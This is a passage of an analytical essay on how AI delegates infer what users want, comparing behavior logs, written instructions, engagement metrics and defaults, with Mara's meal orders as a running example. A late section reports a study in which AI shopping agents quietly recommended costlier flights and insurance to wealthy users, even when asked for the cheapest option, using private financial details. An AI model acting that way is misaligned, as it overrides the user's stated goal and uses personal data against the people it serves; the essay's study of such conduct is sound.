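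We can also define Joe's purified preferences without making any claim about how his mind works. On the inner-agent picture, a preference is rational if sound reasoning produced it. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, wherever they came from. Joe's purified preferences are then those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes fit together but otherwise differ as little as possible from the real Joe's.

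Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to have the cake, his attitudes clash. Intending to have the fruit instead would resolve the clash with a single change, but so would giving up his intention to stay healthy.

Defenders of this approach can break the tie in two ways. If Joe also exercises and goes for checkups, giving up on health would conflict with much else that he does, so choosing the fruit is the smaller change overall. Otherwise, they can appeal to the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. That appeal is reasonable if the aim is to estimate Joe's welfare and his preferences are only evidence about it. It is less reasonable for a delegate that claims to act on Joe's own preferences, because the deciding consideration would come from someone else. The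 belief that Joe must eat fruit today to stay healthy is also doubtful, since one slice of cake will hardly ruin his health.

Thoma argues that talk of hidden preferences conflates two ideas. If hidden preferences are actual states of mind, every inconsistent choice must go against the person's own better judgment, which is hard to believe of people who choose the Allais pattern. If they are only what someone would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Someone who already had all public information might have no desire to read or learn, but that doesn't justify taking away a real person's access to books. Thoma proposes starting from the ends a person already has and correcting only mistakes in reasoning from those ends to a particular choice.

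This helps with choices that vary with context. Even if some of Joe's true preferences vary with context, some of his context-dependent choices may still be open to correction. That depends on how the display swayed him. If he took the cake because he never saw the fruit behind it, he missed information he could have used. But there is nothing to correct if he saw both, liked them equally, and the display merely settled the choice.

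### Widening the menu

Sugden prefers to rank menus rather than ask which dessert is better for Joe. Under his opportunity criterion, as Thoma describes it, a person is better off whenever the menu gains options and loses none, even if their choices from it are inconsistent. Sugden is a contractarian, meaning he wants to justify institutions to each person who lives under them, and he argues that everyone can see the benefit of having more options. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know context sways them might still want whoever acts for them to respect their choices.

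By this standard, a delegate that hides the pizza from Mara at night makes her worse off, even if it does so to protect her health. The criterion works well for a delegate that searches and presents options, but it is less useful for one that has to buy dinner. It cannot compare a menu with only salad to a menu with only pizza, because neither contains the other.

Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that the criterion ignores people who want to limit their own options. Someone who isn't sure what they will want in the future may see such limits as a way to develop, and Schubert doubts that everyone would accept a standard that dismisses this. If Mara locks her delivery app on Sunday, she uses an option she is glad to have, but the lock leaves her fewer options on Wednesday night.

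In a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues that his account leaves room for self-development and that the wish to constrain oneself is less common than Schubert suggests. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he treats a person as the combination of the selves who act at each moment. On this view, the Mara who plans on Sunday has no special authority over the Mara who is hungry on Wednesday.

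The number of people who want locks matters when designing rules for a whole market, since a rule that suits the few who want them could burden everyone else. It matters much less to a delegate with one principal. If Mara asks for a lock, she is the person the delegate has to serve, even if hardly anyone else would want one. But the delegate can't install a lock just because people with similar order histories tend to like them.

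### What behavior cannot settle

Even if Mara has a settled preference, purification requires the delegate to work out from her behavior both what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't separate the two.

The theorem involves three objects that describe a person. The policy, π, is everything the person would do in every situation. The reward function, R, measures how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner, p, is the decision procedure, including its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. By the theorem, for every R and every π there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is one line, since a planner that returns π for every reward function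 meets this condition.

Mara's two options are enough to show what this means. Each row of the table fits a record in which she always orders salad in the morning and pizza at night:

| What she wants | How she decides | What would serve her at night |
|---|---|---|
| Salad in the morning, pizza at night | Always picks what she wants most | Pizza |
| Pizza in the morning, salad at night | Always picks what she wants least | Salad |
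| Salad at every hour | Chooses well in the morning and badly at night | Salad |
| Pizza at every hour | Chooses badly in the morning and well at night | Pizza |
| Nothing in particular | Follows the clock | Either |

Every row predicts her orders perfectly, so the match rate can't help the delegate choose between them. More orders wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the record.

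A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd idea that Mara always picks what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Given a program for any pair that fits her behavior, we can reverse the goal and have the planner reverse it back before using it. This adds only a few characters, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Explanations like "follows the clock" are even simpler, because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce the whole policy, which any pair that fits must contain.

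The proof assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation a sensible observer would accept is more complicated than these empty ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. If they are right, a delegate that prefers simple explanations will tend to reject the sensible one.

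They give a less artificial example of opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win big, and infer from his confident manner that he has the better cards. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only by knowing which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

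We often agree about other people's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone. We assume that people mostly try to get what they want, so we dismiss the idea that Mara always picks what she wants least. But that assumption doesn't tell us whether her mistake is giving in to temptation at night or restraining herself too much in the morning. It would help if she said she prefers salad, but only if we also assume that she usually means what she says.

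The most common assumption researchers have tried in computer models is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. This rules out the possibility that Mara always picks what she wants least. But it also makes any regular error look like a preference, so someone who forgets every month to cancel a subscription appears to want it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) instead built particular biases into their models, such as short-sighted planning and a steep discount on delayed rewards, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, took the more flexible approach of learning the decision procedure itself. It assumed either that the procedure is close to noisy rationality or that the learner can first practice on examples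 where the goal is known. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try and leave open what the minimum assumptions would be.

A model can therefore give Mara's delegate a confident answer, but some of that confidence will come from the model designer's assumptions. If the designer lists temptation as a possible bias but leaves out excessive restraint, the model will tend to infer that she wants salad.

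### What a delegate can correct alone

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume that a customer would rather pay less for the same energy, so we can rank the tariffs by the customer's bill under each, without judging what is good for the customer.

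A delegate with authority over Mara's household bills could switch her to the cheaper tariff without asking, but it would first have to check that the product is the same. She may be paying extra for wind power or a contract that she can leave at any time. When the products are the same, the delegate knows she wants the lower price, so it can learn how often she misjudges complicated prices. It would then have better grounds for checking her arithmetic when she compares loans.

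It could likewise fix a delivery address with the wrong house number, or cancel the second of two identical orders if she meant to place only one. In each case she has already set the goal, and a fact she could check shows that her choice fails to reach it. An option she overlooked needs more care. The delegate may know that she never scrolled down to the curry without knowing whether she would have wanted it. It should show her the curry without changing her pizza order.

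When a correction would mean weighing one of her goals against another, such as health against pleasure or a safe investment against a chance of a larger return, the delegate should ask her to choose. It should also ask her when the correction relies on an estimated bias, as with the patient whose operation depended on whether the physician removed one bias or two. Here the delegate can describe the same choice in another way, as Savage did for himself, so that she can see the conflict and decide whether it bothers her.

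While the patient was still conscious, a delegate could have shown her that her 65% answer doesn't fit the other two. She might have changed an answer, or explained that she fears severe pain more than the survey allowed for. Once she can't answer, someone has to choose a score for her, and her medical record should show who chose the rule that produced it.

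## Learning from behavior, instructions or both

Asking a principal what she wants helps a delegate only if she can put it into words. Suppose a traveler tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may well pick a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, because the traveler never thought to rule one out. It might have learned to avoid such a ticket from her past bookings. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use this example to introduce an experiment on whether people convey more to an AI agent by describing their preferences or by making choices.

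### Predicting choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States online between February and April 2026. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang dropped 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless (one wrote "select A"), leaving 267 participants.

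One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the prompt the participant had written. Each predicted the participant's 13 new choices. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonus came from a lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked. They didn't know their new choices would serve as the test, so they had no incentive to make those choices match their instructions.

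| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy in every row comes from knowing what people in general tend to choose. A participant's prompt added six percentage points, and their 13 choices added nine. The three-point difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 more correct predictions per 13 questions. Claude predicted about as well from the choices as a standard economic model of risk aversion, which reached 75% when fitted to each person's choices.

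Two choices were enough to equal the prompt if they came from questions that people answer differently. Taking $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100 shows that someone is fairly cautious, whereas taking $100 over $40 shows only that they are paying attention. In two of the 13 questions one lottery was clearly better, and answers to those raised the match rate to only 68%. Answers to two of the five hard questions raised it as high as the prompt did, as did answers to two of the six questions that tested for reversals like those in the Allais puzzle. Further choices helped less and less. Years of Mara's orders may therefore be less useful to a delegate than their number suggests, because most orders repeat an earlier one.

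Most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, which gave past choices an advantage because a participant's record usually contained a similar one. Instructions can cover situations that a person has never faced, but this experiment included few of those.

The prompts fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. Words can evidently carry the information, because when Claude described each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, under the same instructions, an agent given only this description did about as well as one given the choices themselves. The participants' own prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. Some participants may have lacked the vocabulary to describe their preferences,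 and others may have lacked the patience. Model-written prompts can fall short too. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 71%, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts.

### Who does better with which

The averages don't show that the better method varied by participant. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants, prompts predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (figures are rounded). Some of this variation is luck, because each question is worth almost eight points and one lucky guess could move someone from one group to another.

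Allais-type reversals explain part of the rest. For participants who showed none in their first 13 choices, the prompt did not do measurably worse than the choices. Each reversal, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these reversals have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory need only describe how much they dislike risk, but someone who also treats certainty as special has to describe that too. Their choices show it without any explanation. But a method like preference purification would change these choices, so behavior has its largest advantage as a predictor for the people whose behavior is most open to dispute as a guide to what they want.

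Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. They mostly picked the agent they thought was more accurate, but they judged accuracy poorly. Those who chose the prompt-based agent thought it was more accurate when on average it was less accurate, and those who chose the other agent greatly overestimated its advantage.

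People may still have some ability to do this task. With about 195 people left after excluding ties, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%, and participants had to decide before seeing any predictions. A delegate could show its principal a few sample decisions before asking them to choose. But a designer can't treat someone's decision to switch on a "learn from my history" setting as evidence that it suits them.

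### When the prompt and the choices disagree

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of evidence at once. Claude's prompt-based and choice-based predictions differed on 25% of questions, and on those questions the agent with both kinds of evidence followed the prompt 67% of the time. GPT-5.4's predictions differed on 28% of questions, and it followed the prompt on 49% of them. They connect this difference to training, because Anthropic trains its models on written principles that give weight to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human ratings. With only one model from each company, that explanation is little more than a plausible guess. Whatever the cause, switching the underlying model could change what a delegate does for the same person, with the same instructions and history, even though nobody decided which evidence should prevail.

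The published figures also let us estimate which input Claude should have trusted. Each question has only two possible answers, so when the predictions differ, exactly one of them is right. The three-point gap in accuracy must come entirely from those cases. If x is the share of them in which the choice-based prediction is right, then

0.25x − 0.25(1 − x) = 0.03

and x is 0.56. The prompt was therefore right in about 44% of the conflicts, yet Claude sided with it in two-thirds of them. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. A delegate that holds both kinds of evidence thus gets a useful warning for free: where they disagree, neither is much better than a coin toss.

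Claude followed the prompt too often if the delegate's job is to predict what the person will do, but this is less clear if its job is to do what the person asked for. People can write down a rule they mean and then break it.

### What a later choice can measure

Every match rate in this experiment compares a prediction with a choice that the same person made within about half an hour. A bias that affected the first 13 choices probably affected the next 13 too, so an agent that reproduced it would score well. Savage reconsidered his answers to the Allais puzzle and changed one. Suppose he had written his corrected rule into a prompt and then reverted to the old pattern on the new lotteries. An agent that followed the prompt would have lost points for doing what he endorsed. The 74% accuracy would be the same whether the participants approved of their choices or regretted them.

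The distinction may not matter much for small lotteries. Ellis and Huang suggest studying settings where people are tempted or want to look good, though they note that a person's true preferences may be unclear there. Online feeds are one such setting. Since before shopping agents existed, researchers have compared what people click with what they say about it.

### A model in which more use means less value

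*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self who share a session of, say, short videos. With probability p, a video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Each video is worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

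The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p), which bring no benefit and cost W each. So for a user who opens the app:

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the value would be negative.

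Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching and nothing else changes.

| Chance that a video pulls the user onward (p) | Videos per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

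A platform that records only session length would record steadily longer sessions down to the fourth row and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the reflective self with no benefit.

Suppose the videos get better instead. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, the reflective self wants eight videos and gets a value of 8 from them. The user in the third row of the table also watches eight but gets a value of 2, so an observer can't distinguish these users by session length.

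Content that is harder to put down is often better too. If each video's value rises with its pull, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, a session's value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when the average session is almost 14 videos long. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until p reaches 0.5, and the session data don't show where that turning point is.

In the model, the platform aims only to make its users better off, but it goes wrong because it assumes their behavior shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from the user's activity. An AI delegate that learns only from behavior has the same problem, even if its designer means it to be loyal to the user.

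The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Bernheim and Rangel reject that as a general rule, and someone who also counts the impulsive self's enjoyment would put the losses in the table lower. The assumption is reasonable for people who complain about the hours they spend on an app, but weaker for Mara, who hasn't said which self she sides with.

Some actions may also reveal more than others about what a user values. In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so opening it is better evidence than watching the next video. A delegate could likewise give Mara's decision to cancel a subscription more weight than her next tap on a menu. But opening the app shows only that a visit is worth something on balance, and the users who get 2 and 8 from their sessions both open it. Real people also open apps on impulse, which the model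 leaves out.

### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Twitter (now X) let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement feed and the ten newest tweets from followed accounts. The users then read these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

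Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed than with the chronological feed, so by revealed preference they like it better. When asked, however, users rated the engagement feed's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement feed's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

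Engagement was thus a poor guide on politics, where a tweet can hold someone's attention by making them angry, but not on everything people read. An audit that reported only the overall rating would have missed this problem. A delegate's match rate can hide a similar problem if most of its decisions are easy.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer partisan posts than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A delegate that follows people's stated preferences may therefore show them posts that favor their own side. Users might have picked some civil posts from opponents if the pool had been larger,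 since half of the tweets on offer came from the engagement feed.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated each tweet in a survey instead of scrolling past most of them. The study also covers a single moment. In a later field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions toward more conservative positions. If the feed was also changing users' opinions, their extra engagement is weak evidence that they had found what they already wanted.

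An AI that infers preferences from behavior can also misread why a user is interested in a topic. Solheim and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, a registry entry for a follow-up experiment, that platforms in an earlier field experiment suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are. The two topics presumably share an audience and a vocabulary, so they look similar in engagement data, but a user could have explained the difference in one sentence.

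Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When these participants put together a feed for an invented person, it was more reliable than an engagement-maximizing feed, and they found it more satisfying. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what would entertain that person. The study excluded people whose words and behavior matched, so it can't show how common the gap is. Participants may also have chosen more high-minded material for someone else than they would for themselves.

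Feeds are an imperfect stand-in for delegates that spend money. A poor video wastes only a minute, and people give little thought to watching it, but they usually think at least briefly before paying for something. The gap between what people choose and what they endorse may be smaller for a year's worth of groceries than for an evening of videos, though it is probably not much smaller for impulse purchases such as late-night pizza.

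### Skill at giving instructions

If clicks mislead, people could instead write down what they want. Some people are better at this than others, and *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) shows how much money that difference can cost. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $20,500, for instance, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500, while neither would gain anything without a deal.

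All participants wrote instructions for both roles and could run unlimited practice negotiations. They also had the same goal, because their bonuses rose with the money their agents gained, so differences in taste can't explain differences in results.

Agents built on the same model reached deals that varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated in person under the same conditions. A numerical summary of each prompt's wording accounted for about 63% of the variation, while the traits that Imas and colleagues measured in the people who wrote the prompts accounted for about 17%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal "machine fluency" and warns that differences in this ability could become a new source of economic inequality. According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk by Imas (2026), the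 gender gap in negotiations between agents was the reverse of the gap in person, so people who bargain well in person do not always brief an agent well.

In *Alex Imas*, an episode of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Imas attributes the wider spread to social norms. People often settle an argument over price by splitting the difference, but the agents did so only when instructed to. One of the hosts objected that a personal agent would soon hand such work to a specialist bargaining agent, so the exact wording of the instructions would matter less. Imas agreed that designers could avoid the problem this way, and described the experiment as proof that the problem can arise.

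A similar problem arises when people misjudge what will work. MIT Sloan reports on a February 2025 contest in which people around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Many assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, but cold and ruthless agents tended to do worse. A delegate told to be ruthless would have failed at its principal's goal by following that instruction. It should at least distinguish the instruction from the goal, and it could run a few practice negotiations and report how a ruthless tone affects the results.

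Learning from behavior wouldn't have helped these people much. A delegate that learned from someone who always accepts the first offer would do the same. When the goal is simply a lower price for the same car, the delegate needs negotiating skill more than evidence about its principal's preferences.

### Vague words and flattering ones

Most goals are less specific than a price, and people tend to describe them in general terms. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how much can be learned from such descriptions. It uses records of 1,396 people who rated how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them in an AI system's answers. These people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

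People who gave a quality high priority favored answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, but they didn't give higher scores to answers that did better on a text measure of that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore informative, but a program couldn't easily have used them to produce an answer they would like. Concrete requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. By this evidence, "nothing heavier than a salad after ten" should help Mara's delegate more than "I care about my health".

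Inferring preferences from behavior worked poorly in the same data. People differed consistently in how much they cared about length, but Chen and colleagues couldn't estimate these differences well from a median of six conversations per person. Information about the individual improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. Ellis and Huang learned much more from two choices, probably because lotteries differ only in their prizes and odds. Two chatbot answers can differ in dozens of ways, and we can't tell from a single choice which difference mattered. Choosing a restaurant meal or voting on a cooperative's budget is more like choosing between chatbot answers than between lotteries.

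Vagueness is fairly simple to fix by asking for specifics, but wishful self-description is harder to deal with. In the podcast, Imas describes an ongoing study with Leo Bernstein. They measure people's preferences over a set of choices, such as how willing they are to wait for a larger reward. Then they ask the same people to program an agent that will actually choose for them from the same options. People give the agent the preferences they aspire to have rather than the ones they show in their own choices.

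When people's instructions differ from their usual behavior, a designer who wants a high match rate would treat the difference as an error and correct for it. But people may endorse what they instructed more than their own habits, and the correction would take away their chance to act on it through the agent. A low match rate for instructions is therefore hard to interpret, because clumsy wording and a sincere wish to act differently both produce it.

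People can also state aspirations without being committed to them. Mara can easily write "only salads from now on" on a Sunday when she is full, and she may be describing the person she would like others to see. Her instruction deserves more trust if she has kept it for a few weeks, including on some evenings when the delegate reminded her that she could drop it. If she cancels it every Wednesday night, the delegate faces the same conflict it already had in her order log.

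### Dividing the work

Behavior is the better source for small decisions that a person makes often, can judge soon afterward and rarely regrets. Mara couldn't easily explain which coffee she likes, but a dozen orders show it. Her log also takes her no effort to produce, and it isn't skewed by how she'd like to see herself. But it can reveal things she never meant to communicate, such as how much she can afford to pay, and a delegate might act on those too.

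Instructions are better for rare decisions, for limits, and for goals that a person has so far failed to act on. The delegate will never learn what Mara thinks about boilers from six votes a year, but she can tell it in two sentences. When her past choices don't show whether she prefers salad or pizza, a specific instruction gives the delegate guidance that it can't get from watching her order more meals.

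Many tasks require learning from both instructions and behavior. When a traveler tells the delegate to buy the cheapest flight, the instruction sets the goal, and past bookings can suggest limits the traveler didn't state, such as the longest acceptable layover. The delegate should treat the longest layover the traveler has accepted as only a guess at that limit, because the traveler may never have been offered a longer one at a good enough price. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the delegate should show the traveler this guess before paying.

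Some systems already help people say what they want. *Compass* (2026) describes a video feed whose users list what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid, and can attach example videos to either list. The examples clarify vague phrases, so users don't have to word them more precisely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees before AI agents bought and sold belongings for them in a week-long marketplace. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) also uses an interview to help people think through their preferences before the system builds their feed.

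Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a delegate could also ask people to correct a written description of their choices. Claude's descriptions predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, and they are in a form people can read and correct, unlike a log of choices. Mara's delegate could write: "You usually order pizza after ten, even on days when you planned a salad. You have never chosen soup." She might reply that the delegate is right about soup but that she wants to stop ordering pizza. The delegate would keep most of the accuracy of her record and learn from her which part of it to follow. This works only if she reads the description, and she may approve a long one without reading it. Ellis and Huang's participants did not review Claude's descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would change.

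Even after such an exchange, her instruction will conflict with her log on some nights. The designer should decide in advance which one the delegate follows, because otherwise the choice may depend on whether it runs on Claude or GPT. A reasonable policy is to follow a specific instruction wherever it clearly applies, until she withdraws it, and to use the log to tell her how well she is keeping to it. If she has overridden her own pizza rule on 14 of the last 20 nights, the delegate should show her that figure when she isn't hungry and ask whether she still wants the rule.

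## Checking that the delegate serves the person and does not reshape them

A delegate can predict Mara accurately and still fail her in two ways that its match rate won't show. It can infer something true about her, such as how much money she has, and use it against her. It can also change the behavior it learns from, so that its predictions come true partly because of what it did.

### What agents do with a user's wealth

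Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave AI agents personal information about users and compared the prices of the options the agents recommended. The study included 325,000 experiments on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each, an agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or computer science doctoral programs and recommended five. The flights cost between $91 and $883. Every user faced the same prices, so an agent could raise a user's costs only by recommending more expensive options.

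The users were 32 invented people, all named Alex. They differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood, with two possible values for each and one person for every combination, so half were wealthy, half were struggling financially, and the two halves matched in everything else. Some agents could look these facts up, some had to infer them from an inbox of ten emails, and some had no information about the user. The flight requests were for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200.

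When the agents could look everything up, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers, though nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with price gaps of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 and $122. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but had a flight price gap of only $13, so an agent can have this information without acting on it.

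Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Its recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for struggling ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of $21 and $20, but they should have had none, because the five cheapest flights are the same for everyone. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user would have had to repeat the search to notice. Asking for a flight under $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents read "cheapest" as the cheapest option this particular person would be comfortable with, and a specific price limit leaves less room for that interpretation.

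Hiding the user's finances almost closed the gap. On flights, it fell from $198 to $4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Hiding other attributes usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. With employment hidden, the insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8, possibly because half of these people had jobs that pointed the opposite way from their finances, so hiding the job removed evidence that might have kept the gap smaller.

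Hiding finances worked in the experiment, but it may not work as well elsewhere. The design made finances independent of everything else, so the agents couldn't infer them from a user's job or neighborhood. Once the researchers hid the finances, the agents had no way to tell the wealthy half from the struggling half, and the gap had to disappear. Outside the experiment, executives in expensive neighborhoods do tend to have money, so a delegate that can't open Mara's bank statements might still guess her income from her address.

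Giving an agent less to read can also backfire. No model had a significant gap when it could see only subject lines, but Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 after it read two emails and $59 after it read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. When limited to two emails, it opened the two about finances in 97% of runs. Reading the other eight probably reduced the influence of those two.

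### Taste or a guess about money

Some of this steering could reflect what users actually prefer. Wealthy travelers may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a good human assistant who heard only "find me a flight" would take that into account. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and they can't say whether the wealthy users would have been worse off, because the study had no real users. Their invented people were also extreme. One tax email reports capital gains of $847,000, and its counterpart reports wages of $31,400.

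However, the agents steered wealthy users toward higher prices more than they steered struggling users toward lower ones. With private context, they recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for struggling users than those they recommended without personal information. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less. This looks more like upselling than fitting each person's taste, although the agents may have started with fairly cheap options and had little room to go lower.

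Wealth is indirect evidence because it shows what Mara could pay for legroom, but not whether she cares about it. If she bought a better seat on eight of her last ten trips, the delegate has a good reason to suggest one and doesn't need to examine her finances. Once she asks for the cheapest flight, her taste for comfort no longer matters, because she has already weighed it against the price.

Priyanshu and colleagues also object to using the information, even when the user benefits. A person can let an agent read their inbox to sort the mail without agreeing that a pension statement should affect which flights they see.

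### A default that looks like a preference

A delegate needs no private information to distort what it learns. Suppose Mara likes ramen and dumplings equally. She accepts whichever dish the delegate has preselected 60% of the time, and otherwise she chooses each dish half the time. If the delegate always preselects ramen, the share of ramen in her orders is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Her log now seems to show a strong preference for ramen. A delegate that predicts ramen every time has a match rate of 80%. Without a default, no prediction could have beaten 50%, so the default has raised the delegate's match rate by 30 points even though the delegate has learned nothing about her taste.

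The same log could come from people with quite different tastes:

| How often she accepts the default | Ramen's share of her other choices | Ramen's share when ramen is the default | Ramen's share when dumplings are the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% of the time | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% of the time | 20% | 80% | 5% |

The person in the bottom row actually prefers dumplings. The delegate can tell these three people apart only by swapping the default. The difference between the last two columns is the rate at which each person accepts defaults.

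*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) develops this idea for whole populations, using data on automatic enrollment in pension plans. Under plausible assumptions, an analyst can identify the preferences of people who choose the same way whatever the default is. To identify everyone else's, the analyst must also know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to defaults. The same difficulty arises with a single person. Mara may accept defaults mainly when she is tired, and she may prefer one of the two dishes on those nights.

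So far the default has changed only her orders, but it could change her tastes too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. After a year of ramen, Mara may really prefer it. Swapping the default would then show that she prefers ramen, but not how she came to prefer it. If a ramen restaurant had paid for the default, this would be what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants.

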